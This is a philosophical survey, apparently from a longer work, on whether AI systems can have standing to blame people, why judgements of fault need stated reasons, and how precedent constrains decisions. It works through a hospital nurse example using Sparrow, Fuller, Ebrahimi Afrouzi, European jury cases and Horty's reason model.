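The ward example easily supports the first step. If an older nurse once skipped the same check, harmed a patient, and has thought about it ever since, "You have to do the check every time" means more coming from her than from a student who read it in the manual that morning. But the student's statement is just as true, and he might be just as entitled to make it. Even if the patient is a shallow man who has never thought seriously about anything, the nurse still owes him an answer. So standing to blame doesn't require much moral authority.

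Sparrow could retreat to a weaker requirement, perhaps that critics need only the sort of life in which a person can gain or lose moral authority. The patient and the student have such lives, but the program doesn't. Sparrow himself says that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, whereas a shallow man is at least foolish and could have been wise.

The requirement of a face and body is the weakest part of the argument. People take reproaches seriously in letters from someone they have never met, and a person with a paralysed face can reproach others in earnest. Sparrow can reply that the letter's writer has a human life, but that would make the life the requirement rather than the face and body. In later work with Gene Flenady, he concedes that this line of thought is controversial, since much of Western philosophy denies any necessary connection between mental states and bodily expression.

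Remorse makes the argument stronger against a machine that blames than against one that advises. Suppose the pump's log was wrong and the nurse had done the second check. A colleague who had accused her would owe her an apology and might be ashamed of himself. The program could correct the record and display the word "sorry", but Sparrow struggles to imagine that a machine could ever feel remorse. If Sparrow is right, the program does not run the risk that human accusers do of being blamed in turn for an unjust accusation.

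Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers Sparrow with another version of "Life-support". Adam has an AI companion, Hal, which has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Time is short, and Adam is so distressed that he considers tossing a coin. He realises nobody knew his father better than he did, and that Hal is best placed to work out what Adam himself would want. He accepts Hal's help, knowing he will still be responsible. Gogoshin thinks we wouldn't criticise Adam for this, which seems right.

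But Hal is useful to Adam because it can predict Adam's values, and Gogoshin grants that Hal doesn't need any of its own. A similar companion might tell the nurse that, by her own standards, she should have done the check. If she agreed, she would be blaming herself, and the companion would have provided a fact about her, as an old diary might.

Gogoshin also suggests that an adviser's moral standing comes from what values they hold and how far they have lived by them, which is close to Todd's account. A machine might follow its own advice more consistently than people do. Hal would then have a better record than most human critics, though it is still an open question whether Hal has any values to live by. Gogoshin claims only that nobody has yet shown that a machine can't have values, and points out that people also get many of their values from outside themselves.

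### Whether a machine asserts anything

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) apply the idea of standing behind one's words to assertion in general. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim is an action that commits the speaker to other claims and actions. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper must accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is aluminium, and be prepared to defend the claim. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire can't really mean it, because he doesn't know that he should now grab his favourite toy and run.

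On this view, the difficulty for the supply program arises before anyone asks about its standing:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it towards others, who may challenge it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for their outputs.
3. Machines therefore assert nothing, and their outputs justify beliefs only where people accept responsibility for them.
4. To blame someone openly is, among other things, to assert that they did wrong.
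5. A machine that speaks only for itself therefore cannot openly blame anyone.

Sparrow and Flenady argue for the first three steps, and the conclusion about blame is again an inference. That conclusion goes further than denying that the machine has standing. If it is correct, the nurse has no reason to ask, "Who are you to blame me?", because nobody has blamed her.

Sparrow and Flenady compare the outputs of AI to a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as one might from a photocell. So when Sparrow and Flenady write that machine outputs in themselves give us no reason for belief, they must mean that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. The outputs can still be evidence, so their argument allows the nurse to learn something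 from the message.

The program's message implies that she skipped the check and that she was at fault, but she can learn more from it about the first than the second. Someone can test how reliable the program is about skipped checks by comparing its messages with what happened on the ward. There is no such test for fault. Comparing the messages with the conclusions of disciplinary panels would only show how well the program predicts those conclusions.

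Sparrow and Flenady rely on a wide consensus that machines can't be responsible. Their own explanation again involves faces and bodies, but they say any other explanation will do, so their argument doesn't depend on Sparrow's claims about the body. It wouldn't apply to the unfeeling but responsible agents that Semler thinks are possible.

They also consider a machine that can trace the connections between concepts. They note that ChatGPT can state that red things are coloured and not green, but it can't stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. Yet driverless cars do stop at red lights, and a car company could connect a language model to one. The question of responsibility remains. A hospital can switch off a program that sends false accusations, much as a professional body can strike off a nurse. The nurse would lose her livelihood and reputation, but it is unclear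 that the program would lose anything. Véliz similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell as punishment would be just for show, because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it.

The claim that assertion requires responsibility is disputed. Sparrow and Flenady mention a book by Cappelen and Dever (2021) which argues that AI outputs have conceptual content, but they do not respond to its case. They say we ordinarily trust machines because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for them. Nobody has vouched for the message to the nurse, so on their account it does not count as an assertion.

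### The case for robot rebukes

Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, argue that robots should sometimes rebuke people. They begin with their own experiments, in which participants imagined or watched a person ordering a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room with two. The robot asked which one, and afterwards participants were more inclined to think that destroying a computer was permissible. A talking robot that ignores a moral problem can therefore weaken people's standards without anyone intending it, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that such a robot should be able to object.

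Zhu and colleagues defend this with an interpretation of early Confucian ethics in which people's duties come from their roles, such as parent, friend or minister. On this view, a good friend should tell you when you are about to do wrong, even if it is impolite. They give a robot teammate a similar role. Its rebukes should help people develop what the Confucian philosopher Mencius called the heart of shame, from which righteousness can grow. In time, people should learn to blame themselves and need the robot's rebukes less.

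This comes close to an argument that machines can have standing, although Zhu and colleagues do not put it that way. A role on the ward would explain why the injection was the robot's business. But much of their argument concerns the benefits of rebukes, and being useful does not give a machine standing to blame, just as it does not give a smoke alarm standing. They themselves say that technology can help people towards self-reflection even if the technology is incapable of it.

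The appeal to roles also has difficulties. The hospital gives the robot its role, so any authority that comes with it seems to belong to the hospital. A friend's right to be demanding also seems to depend on caring how you turn out. Zhu and colleagues want robots to model people's mental states and to have empathy, and engineers have built models that simulate or emulate empathy. These abilities might make a rebuke more tactful, but Véliz would deny that they amount to caring. Roles can also count against rebuking someone. Zhu and colleagues accept that Confucians might not encourage a son to rebuke his father, so a robot built as the nurse's assistant might have less right to rebuke her than one built as her teacher.

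Zhu and colleagues also prefer the rebuke to come before the wrong. Confucius advised against censuring what is already past, and they think a robot does more good by objecting to a bad intention than by complaining afterwards. On the ward, this would mean warning, before the injection, that nobody had recorded the second check. Even the hypocritical colleague could properly give that warning, so standing matters least for the rebukes they most favour. Their view gives much less support to the message the nurse received, which came after the harm.

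Elder, in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, is sympathetic to Zhu and colleagues' proposal but finds a puzzle in research on teaching. Students often took a teacher's criticism of a draft as a personal attack and revised very little. They revised much more when they thought the comments came from a computer. Language learners also seemed more willing to make mistakes in front of a robot tutor. Robots apparently helped because people did not feel judged by them, whereas Zhu and colleagues want robots' rebukes to produce shame.

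Elder proposes that a robot can occupy a role the way a cartoon represents a face. It provides the outline of a teacher or friend without the details that a nervous student reads as hostile. People can then treat the rebuke as part of an "as-if" exercise and measure themselves against their own ideals. Elder also raises the Confucian principle that the names of roles should be used correctly, which might forbid calling a machine a friend. But Confucians understand persons partly through their roles, so Elder thinks excluding robots from the start would beg the question. She leaves open whether robots can fully occupy such roles.

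If Elder is right that robots' rebukes work because nobody seems to be judging, their success does not show that robots have standing to blame, since people are benefiting from the absence of a critic. This inference goes beyond Elder's conclusion, which is about how people learn from shame.

### Whether a true criticism needs an entitled critic

Sparrow remarks that the same sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that someone might decide to take a moral message on a tea towel seriously without knowing who put it there or why. The manufacturer probably printed it only to sell tea towels. This suggests more generally, though Gogoshin doesn't quite say so, that a true criticism deserves an answer whatever its source.

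The view is right if an "answer" means thinking about whether the criticism is true and acting accordingly. If the nurse deletes the program's message without checking it, she may repeat the mistake, which would be unfair to her next patient. Sparrow can agree, since he accepts that books and machines can supply information that helps people think about what they should do.

The view is mistaken if an "answer" means a reply that she owes to the critic. Even if the message is true, whatever she owes the patient and the hospital, she owed before the program sent it. She doesn't have to explain herself to the program, and she doesn't wrong it by closing the window. The program's position is weaker than that of the stranger in the supermarket. He may have no right to an explanation, but he is someone she could explain herself to, and he would have reason to complain if she insulted him.

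Even the duty to consider criticism has limits. A program can generate reprimands faster than a nurse can investigate them, and if most fail to account for misleading labels and false alarms, she can reasonably stop reading them. The source of a criticism is therefore evidence of whether it deserves attention, even where the source's standing to blame doesn't matter. To decide whether this message is worth her time, the nurse would need to know what it was based on and whether the program took the label into account.

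## Why should a judgement of responsibility give reasons?

The hospital holds a disciplinary hearing. The ward records show that the nurse gave the injection and that nobody did the second check, but they don't show why she skipped it. She might have wanted to leave early. A patient across the corridor might have stopped breathing. A colleague might have told her, wrongly, that he had already done the check, or the hospital might never have taught her the rule. The records and the harm would be the same in all four cases, but she is to blame in the first, has a justification in the second, and has at least a partial excuse in the other two.

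A judgement of blame is therefore partly an assessment of the reasons on which someone acted. Many other official decisions don't depend on such reasons. The police can usually defend a speeding fine by showing that the camera was accurate, because it makes no difference why the driver was in a hurry. The panel can't defend a finding of fault that way, because it has to respond to the nurse's reasons. If she says that her colleague claimed to have done the check, the panel has to answer that it doesn't believe her, that she should have looked for his signature, or that she is right.

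She may also have forgotten the check, and so had no reason for skipping it. The panel must then consider the reasons she overlooked, such as the danger to the patient, and whether anything excuses the oversight, such as being in the fourteenth hour of a shift.

A judgement of responsibility needs reasons that someone could use to defend it, but not everyone who blames has to state them. The patient can resent the nurse for good reasons and tell nobody what they are. Whether a panel or a court must state its reasons is a separate question.

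### Explanation and justification

Suppose the panel finds against the nurse just before lunch, and a researcher later shows that hungry panels are harsher. Her result helps to explain the finding, in the sense of saying what caused it, but doesn't justify it, because the panel's hunger is not a reason to find anyone at fault. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) uses such research on judges to illustrate the difference, while noting that other scholars dispute the results.

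A good statement of reasons gives the considerations that led the panel to its finding, and those considerations support the finding. But a statement can justify a finding without explaining how the panel reached it. A chairman who dislikes the nurse's accent may write a sound justification that had no influence on his decision. The reverse can also happen. A colleague may admit that he voted against her because he was angry about the patient, which explains his vote but doesn't justify it.

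When engineers explain a computer system's output, they usually describe its causes. They might show that the number of night shifts in the nurse's record raised her score by a fifth. She would then know what had produced the score, but not why night shifts should count against her when, if anything, they are part of her excuse.

### Taking part in the decision

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) based the case for reasoned decisions on the people a decision affects. Adjudication is the process by which a judge, tribunal or arbitrator settles a dispute after hearing the parties. Fuller defined it by how the parties take part. People take part in an election by voting, in a contract by bargaining, and in adjudication by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Even an impartial judge at a livestock fair isn't adjudicating in this sense,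 because he need not let the owners argue.

If the nurse can take part only by arguing, the argument is pointless unless it can affect the result. Fuller wrote that the whole proceeding "becomes a farce" if the decision makes no pretence of being rational. By contrast, an election can settle who governs even if the voters can't defend their preferences, and a farmer who swaps potatoes for onions need only say that the swap suited both sides.

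Fuller found a similar structure in the verb "to accuse", which presupposes an accuser, an accused person, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle by which the act may be condemned. The drug program's message to the nurse described an act and gave at least the outline of a principle, that checks protect patients, but there was nobody to hear her answer.

Fuller's argument doesn't quite show that the panel must state its reasons. A panel could listen carefully, let her arguments change its mind, and announce only the result. Her participation would then have had a point, but she couldn't know that. If the panel instead writes that the label would not have misled a second nurse who compared the vial with the prescription, she can see that someone considered her excuse and where she disagrees.

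A benefit agency's website might invite a claimant to give her side of the story before a program decides whether she committed fraud. The invitation is a sham if what she writes has no effect on the decision. Even if it does, she needs to know whether her excuse helped because it was a good one or because it was long and correctly spelled.

Fuller thought that adjudication suits some questions badly, because too many things depend on one another for the parties to argue about them separately. His example was dividing a collection of paintings that two museums had inherited in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne. Fuller warned that findings of fault can hide the same difficulty, even though they look simpler. A court might hold that a railway was negligent in not building an underpass at a particular crossing. If the other crossings on the line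 are all like it, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses at every one, and blasting accidents during the work might kill more people than the crossings would have.

A finding against the nurse could have the same defect. If two nurses were caring for thirty patients that night, a panel that blames her for skipping the check also implies something about how every nurse on a short-staffed ward should divide her time. People are more likely to notice this implication if the panel has to write down why she was at fault.

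### Reasons and later cases

Frederick Schauer, an American legal theorist, argued that a stated reason is more general than the decision it supports, so it commits whoever gives it in later cases. The panel's decision concerns one nurse, but its reason might be that a misleading label does not excuse someone who skips a check designed to catch misleading labels. That reason would also apply to other nurses, including any the chairman likes.

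Suppose a panel finds someone at fault and gives its reason. If a favourite of the chairman later does the same thing and the panel lets him off, it must identify a relevant difference between the two cases, withdraw its earlier reason, or be inconsistent. If it had announced only "at fault" and "not at fault", nobody could have told from the decisions alone that anything was wrong.

*Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009) retells Fuller's example of a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The rule is meant to keep homeless people from spending the night there, but a tired businessman nods off after missing his train. Fuller thought it would be absurd to apply the rule to him. Suppose a magistrate agrees and explains that the businessman was only waiting for the next train. The magistrate will then find it hard to fine a homeless man who fell asleep with a ticket in his pocket. If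 the real reason was the businessman's good suit, the magistrate will be reluctant to write that down.

This commitment is risky because the panel can't foresee every later case. A reason that seems right for a misleading label may be too harsh when the hospital pharmacy has put the wrong drug in a correctly labelled vial. The panel can reduce the risk by giving a narrower reason, but one that fits only this nurse would hardly be a reason.

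A language model can easily give a general principle for each of its verdicts, but the principle is not a commitment unless the model or its user has to follow it in later cases. How far earlier decisions should constrain later ones is a question of precedent.

### The judicial duty to state reasons

Many legal systems turn these considerations into a duty, which *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes as judges' obligation to give reasons whenever they rule in a case. In Europe, this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges need not discuss everything the parties raise, but they should address arguments that could change the outcome. A court trying the nurse, for example, would normally have to address the misleading label.

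Hendrickx identifies transparency, accountability and legitimacy as three aims of the duty. Reasons make a decision transparent if they let the nurse see how the court got from the evidence to its conclusion. They make the judge accountable because other people can examine and criticise what she wrote. They support the court's legitimacy by showing that the judge, who may be unelected, is applying the law and not her own preferences.

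Judges have already used chatbots for some of this work. In Hendrickx's examples, a Colombian judge asked ChatGPT legal questions in a case about medical costs for an autistic child, an Indian judge used it to help justify refusing bail to a man accused of assault and murder, and a British appeal judge used it to write part of a judgment. She also cites a UNESCO survey covering more than 90 countries, in which 6 to 9 per cent of the judges said they used a chatbot for work daily or weekly. Hendrickx concludes that these systems can strengthen the legitimacy of judicial decisions in some ways and damage it in others.

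When a machine writes the reasons, they can serve some of the three aims and not others. A chatbot may well produce a clearer account of the law than an overworked judge would. But if the judge had already made up her mind and asked only for supporting paragraphs, that account doesn't show how she reached her decision. She can still be accountable for the decision, provided she has checked the paragraphs and is prepared to defend them as her own. A judge who reads a chatbot's summary of the case law and changes her mind is in a better position, because the summary contributed to her reasoning.

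### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that software would be unfit to replace judges even if it never made a mistake. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. Such a Martian could predict every word of a judgment by calculating where the ink would land. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts judgments equally well from the patterns of words in earlier texts. He then imagines people giving these creatures the judges' jobs.

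Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster's true answer is that certain strings of letters tend to follow certain others. That answer might be an excellent explanation of the order, but it doesn't even attempt to show that Tom ought to pay. The argument against AI judges runs as follows:

1. Correlations can be good grounds for predicting what a judge would write.
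2. Correlations of this kind are not a rationale for a judgment, because they don't purport to justify it.
3. A judge should decide on the basis of a rationale that at least purports to justify the decision.
4. A system that decides only by correlation therefore fails as a judge, even if its judgments match a good judge's word for word.
5. AI systems decide only by correlation.
6. AI systems therefore fail as judges.

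The method is acceptable for some other jobs. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since her forecasts rest on correlations anyway. Even a judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule satisfies the third step, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question. Unlike Véliz's argument about unfeeling machines, this argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to grant that the monster understands what it writes.

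The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects the third step. He thinks an AI judge should offer persuasive reasons that support its decision, but need not explain how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a spectator could also think of good reasons for the monster's order, but that wouldn't mean the monster decided on the basis of those reasons. He adds that the law often leaves several outcomes open, and that one of them is then right partly because it was reached by deciding on reasons.

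His second reply is better. Careful people could disagree about how much the ignored alarm adds to the nurse's fault, so there may be no correct answer for a system to match. She can reasonably demand instead that someone weigh the alarm. Volokh's position is more attractive where the answer is obvious. If the nurse skipped the check to watch a football match and can test every sentence of the reasons against the evidence, it is less clear what she loses when those reasons didn't produce the verdict.

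Human judges may also decide for reasons other than the ones they write down. The Legal Realists, American jurists prominent in the 1930s, suspected that this was common. Schauer thinks that how far legal reasoning determines outcomes varies with the subject, the level of the court and the place. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if human judges lacked a rationale too, that would be a criticism of human judges, not an argument for machines. But if they did lack one, the comparison on which much of his case depends would be weaker, because he defends existing courts partly for deciding cases by reasons.

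### Do language models work like the monster?

The fifth step is Ebrahimi Afrouzi's assumption that AI systems predict what people would regard as correct, and that they "decide" only in a metaphorical sense. His example is social media moderation software, which flags the posts it predicts a human moderator would flag.

This description fits simple classifiers well, and it also fits the first stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. But developers then train the model further by rewarding some outputs over others. If they reward only correct solutions to mathematical problems, the model is no longer just predicting what a person would write, since the person might have got the answer wrong. Developers have no list of correct answers for judgements of fault, so they have to rely more heavily on how people, or other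 models, rate the outputs. His description is therefore closer to the truth for judgements of blame than for mathematics.

We also can't infer how a system works now from how it learned. Law students learn from many decided cases, and some of them learn to apply a rule. A model trained on text might likewise represent the rule about second checks and compare the nurse's conduct with it. Or it might respond to the words "agency nurse" because they often appear in reports that end badly. A thought experiment can't show which of these a given model does.

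Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers a related objection, that human reasoning also consists of brain processes that have nothing to do with justification. He replies that brain processes correspond to the currents in a computer's circuits, while a judge's conscious reasoning is at a higher level and can't be reduced to them. He takes statistical processing to be the computer's higher level already, but that is the point in dispute. If a model can apply a rule through statistical processing, there is a further level, and we can't learn much about it from the monster. He calls a computer judge with a real rationale pure fiction, but he doesn't show that it is impossible.

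None of this shows that current models have a rationale. A model can write that the second check exists to catch misleading labels, but the monster could write that too. Only experiments on the models themselves can show whether the written reason contributed to the verdict.

The low standard in the third step also has the odd consequence that a few lines of code could seem to meet it, while a far more capable language model might not. A programmer could write a program that follows a rule by recording a breach whenever the records show neither a second check nor an emergency. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that the program decides nothing, just as he says that the law, not the traffic light, requires drivers to stop. Either way, the program would be a terrible judge of blame because it can't consider what the nurse's colleague told her, and blaming someone fairly requires more than having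 a rule among one's grounds.

In a more recent version of the argument, the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira holds that a court's authority depends on a justification that a human judge has written and can defend, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He too claims that statistical systems produce correlations and not reasons specific to the case. But requiring a human author would exclude a machine however it worked, so the requirement doesn't depend on that claim. It needs a separate defence, perhaps that only a person can take responsibility for a justification.

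### Juries

Juries convict people of the most serious crimes without giving reasons, and in many legal systems their verdicts count as fair. Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards this as a powerful objection and sketches three replies, without claiming that any of them fully succeeds.

One reply is that juries decide questions of fact, which don't need the same kind of justification. He recognises that this might make an AI juror acceptable. But a jury that tries the nurse for criminal negligence has to decide whether her conduct was bad enough to count as that, which it can't determine from the pump's log. Another reply is that each juror votes for a reason, even if the twelve of them share no single reason. The third is that these reasons exist although the jurors keep them secret, whereas the reasons attached to a machine's verdict were never its basis. The last two replies are more plausible, but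 they defend only the requirement that a judge have reasons. They don't explain why a disciplinary panel should have to publish its reasons when a jury doesn't.

Under European human rights law, other parts of a trial can partly make up for a lack of stated reasons. The leading decision is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). Richard Taxquet stood trial for the murder of a minister of state and the attempted murder of the minister's partner. The Court recounts that the jury had to answer 31 questions, four of which concerned him, and that he was sentenced to twenty years. One question asked whether he was guilty because he had carried out the offence, given help without which it could not have happened, or brought it about through such means as gifts, promises or threats. He could not tell from a "yes" which of these the jury had found.

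The court found the trial unfair. Dalloz (2011), a French legal publisher, reports that Taxquet could not tell from the indictment or the questions which evidence had persuaded the jurors. But the court did not require juries to give reasons. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* lists the safeguards that can make up for the absence of reasons: adequate directions from the judge, questions specific to the defendant, and a right of appeal. Rules of evidence also help by keeping some unreliable or prejudicial material from the jurors.

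Such safeguards let a defendant reconstruct part of the jury's reasoning. Suppose the judge tells the jurors to convict the nurse only if they are sure that she knew the rule, had time for the check and faced no emergency. If they follow these directions and convict her, she knows that they rejected her defence on all three points, but not why.

That gap matters most for excuses, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* shows. A Belgian jury found Geneviève Lhermitte guilty of premeditated offences. It then had to say whether it was established that she had a mental disorder, or a severe mental disturbance or defect, that made her incapable of controlling her actions. The jury answered "no", and she received a life sentence. That answer could reflect quite different judgements of her. The jurors might have believed that she had no disorder, that she had one but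 could control herself, or that the evidence was too weak to establish either point.

In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to a fair trial of a woman convicted in Belgium. According to the court's summary, an earlier ruling in her case had held that she could understand her conviction from the jury's questions, the sentencing judgment and a later judgment of Belgium's Court of Cassation. The dissenting judges thought she could not tell why the Belgian courts had held her criminally responsible. They seem right about her claim that she couldn't help what she did, because reasons for a sentence can show how gravely a court regards an offence without showing why it rejected such a claim.

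An automated system could use some of these safeguards. The hospital could make it answer separate questions about the nurse's knowledge, her workload and the alarm, and could remove irrelevant details such as her nationality from the file. But directions help in a jury trial because we can expect most jurors to understand and try to follow them, whereas somebody would have to test whether a machine does. Jurors also usually hear only one case, so a prejudiced jury harms one defendant, while a single system might judge nurses in hundreds of hospitals and make the same mistake about all of them.

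Belgium decided that safeguards were not enough and, after an earlier ruling in Taxquet's case, passed a law requiring its jury courts to state the main reasons for a conviction. Norway's Supreme Court required judges to do something similar in exceptional cases. One judge of the European Court of Human Rights questioned these reforms, because the jury reaches the verdict and the professional judges take no part in its deliberations. The same doubt would arise if a hospital used one program to find the nurse at fault and another to write the reasons. The second program might produce a good defence of the finding, but the nurse would not know whether any of the reasons in it had led to the finding.

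## What does precedent require, and can a machine follow it?

Two years before the nurse's hearing, the same disciplinary panel heard a similar case. Another nurse had skipped the second check and injected the wrong drug from a vial with a misleading label, and the panel excused her because of the label. That was arguably too lenient, since the second check exists partly to catch misleading labels. But the decision still stands, and the nurse now cites it in her defence.

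How much the earlier decision helps the nurse depends on what kind of authority it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates theoretical from practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which a court made it are good evidence that it was correct, for example because the judges were experienced and had plenty of time. It has practical authority if it partly determines what the law is, so later courts have to follow it even if they think it was wrong. English and American courts give precedents practical authority. French courts officially don't, although a vast body of cases has grown up around the five short articles of the Code civil on civil wrongs. The nurse's argument is strongest if her hospital gives its earlier decisions practical authority, as English courts do.

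### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The panel could follow the earlier case and excuse the nurse too. It could distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference, such as the alarm she dismissed, and leave the earlier decision in force. Or, if it has the power, it could overrule that decision by declaring it wrong, so nobody would have to follow it.

Many courts can distinguish decisions that they have no power to overrule. The English Court of Appeal, for example, could distinguish decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, but could not overrule them. Even a court that may overrule its own decisions usually needs a stronger reason than disagreement, such as that the earlier decision was plainly wrong.

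No two cases are identical, so a precedent applies only if the cases match in the relevant respects, which depends on how we describe them. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable to her even though she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bottle can be described as a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, or something that could injure people if its maker was careless. The panel's earlier decision has the same ambiguity. It might be about misleading labels, manufacturers' mistakes, or anyone else's mistake on which a nurse relies. On the widest reading, it would also help a nurse whose colleague wrongly told her he had done the check.

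### The reason model

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argues in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a court setting a precedent weighs the reasons in the case before it, and later courts must treat the result as correct. On this view, the panel's decision two years ago did not create a rule that a misleading label excuses a skipped check. Lamond rejects the idea that precedents create rules because it is hard to reconcile with distinguishing. If the panel blames the nurse because of the alarm, it departs from the supposed rule, yet lawyers don't normally think that distinguishing a case changes the law.

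The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory, the reason model, which Mullins (2026) states clearly in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. The model describes a dispute by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A precedent consists of all the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which is one or more of the factors that favoured the outcome. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case, whether taken singly or in combination.

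For the nurse's hospital, let *b*1 stand for the skipped check, which counts towards blame, and *e*1 for the misleading label, which counts towards excuse. The earlier case is then:

- Factors: {*b*1, *e*1}
- Outcome: excuse
- Reason: {*e*1}
- Ranking: {*b*1} < {*e*1}

A set of precedents is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first. A panel may decide a new case for a given reason only if adding that decision keeps the precedents consistent. Precedent requires an outcome if no reason for the opposite outcome would pass this test.

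A third nurse skipped the check, relied on a misleading label and was also exhausted (*e*2), so her factors are {*b*1, *e*1, *e*2}. The only available reason for blaming her is the skipped check. If the panel blamed her for that, it would be ranking *b*1 above the two excuses together, and so above *e*1 alone. But the precedent ranks *e*1 above *b*1, so the panel has to excuse her. This is the expected result, because her case is like the earlier one with an extra excuse.

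The nurse whose hearing is under way has no such luck. She skipped the check and relied on the label, but she also dismissed the alarm (*b*2), so her factors are {*b*1, *b*2, *e*1}. The panel now has four options:

| Verdict and reason | Effect on the ranking | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the skipped check | *b*1 above *e*1 | No |
| Blame for the dismissed alarm | *b*2 above *e*1, with or without *b*1 | Yes |
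| Blame for both together | *b*1 and *b*2 together above *e*1 | Yes |
| Excuse because of the label | *e*1 above *b*1, *b*2 and both together | Yes |

The precedent rules out one way of deciding her case but doesn't determine the outcome. Mullins's own example has the same structure. An airline refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile, and a court allows the refusal because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is in a cage or on a lead. Another passenger then wants to bring her assistance dog, which poses the same risk and is also restrained. The court may rule for her because she needs the dog's assistance, but not merely because the dog is on a lead.

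The panel's choice of reason also affects later nurses. Suppose one does the second check, which doesn't reveal the mistake, but relies on a misleading label and dismisses an alarm. If the panel blamed our nurse only for dismissing the alarm, it must blame this nurse too, because the alarm now outranks the label. If it blamed our nurse for skipping the check and dismissing the alarm together, it can still excuse the later nurse. Distinguishing a precedent therefore lets the present panel avoid following it, but adds to the constraints on later panels.

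If the panel announces only "at fault", nobody can tell which row of the table applies. An auditor could still check whether the case offered a reason for blame that the precedents allow. Our nurse's case did, so the verdict would pass even if the panel actually blamed her for the skipped check alone, which the precedent forbids. A verdict of blame against the exhausted nurse would fail, because her case offered no allowed reason. Without the panel's reasons, then, an auditor can catch verdicts that no allowed reason could justify, but can't tell whether the panel followed the precedents when they left the verdict open.

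### Whether the stated reason really matters

Horty also presents a simpler theory, the result model, which doesn't use the stated reason. Under this model, a court has to repeat an earlier outcome only if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome, meaning it has every factor that favoured the outcome in the earlier case and no opposing factor that the earlier case lacked. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning.

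The two models disagree if the earlier case contained an excuse that the panel didn't mention. Perhaps it was also the earlier nurse's first week on the ward, but the panel said only that the label excused her. Now a nurse with ten years' experience skips the check and relies on a misleading label. Under the reason model, the panel must excuse her, because the label outweighs the skipped check. Under the result model, it may blame her, because her case lacks one of the factors that favoured the earlier nurse.

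A panel that wanted to blame the experienced nurse might say that the earlier decision depended on both the label and the inexperience. Mullins calls this "restrictive reinterpretation", and some courts do it. Under the English doctrine of common employment, employers were not liable for injuries that one employee caused to another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier cases as applying only to employees in the same enterprise or activity.

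Mullins proves that if later courts can freely lengthen the reason in every precedent, the reason model collapses into the result model. Each precedent ends up with the longest reason its facts allow, and the earlier court's choice of a shorter one no longer constrains later courts. If courts do have this freedom, judges' stated reasons bind much less than they seem to.

Mullins replies that restrictive reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. It can't change the earlier facts or outcome, or add a reason that the facts didn't support, but it takes away some of the earlier court's authority, so a later court needs a power to do it. Mullins also concedes that a court's wording may constrain later courts only informally, through its reception in related cases. Even on this weaker view, a panel that reinterprets the earlier decision must do so openly, and the experienced nurse can object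 that first weeks had nothing to do with that decision. She can quote the earlier panel's reason in support, which she couldn't do if the panel had given none.

### Programs that argue from cases

Computer scientists began building programs that compare legal cases long before language models existed. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s, dealt with American trade secret disputes. Given the facts of a dispute, it found a helpful precedent for one side, answered for the other side by distinguishing that precedent or citing a counterexample, and then offered a rebuttal, leaving the decision to the user.

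The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes HYPO as treating cases as sets of factors. One of its examples is the Yokana case, which the defendant won. An employee had brought the plaintiff's product information to the defendant, a fact that favoured the plaintiff. But the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, and competitors could have worked it out by taking the product apart. A lawyer with a similar case would need to know which of these facts were present in it and which side each one favoured.

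HYPO itself used dimensions, which also recorded how strongly a fact favoured one side. One dimension was the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built HYPO's successor, CATO, to teach law students. CATO replaced dimensions with simpler factors and arranged these in a hierarchy, which helps a student argue that a difference between two cases is unimportant. If a hospital's hierarchy put exhaustion and short staffing under "unable to take normal care", a nurse on a short-staffed ward could cite a precedent about an exhausted nurse.

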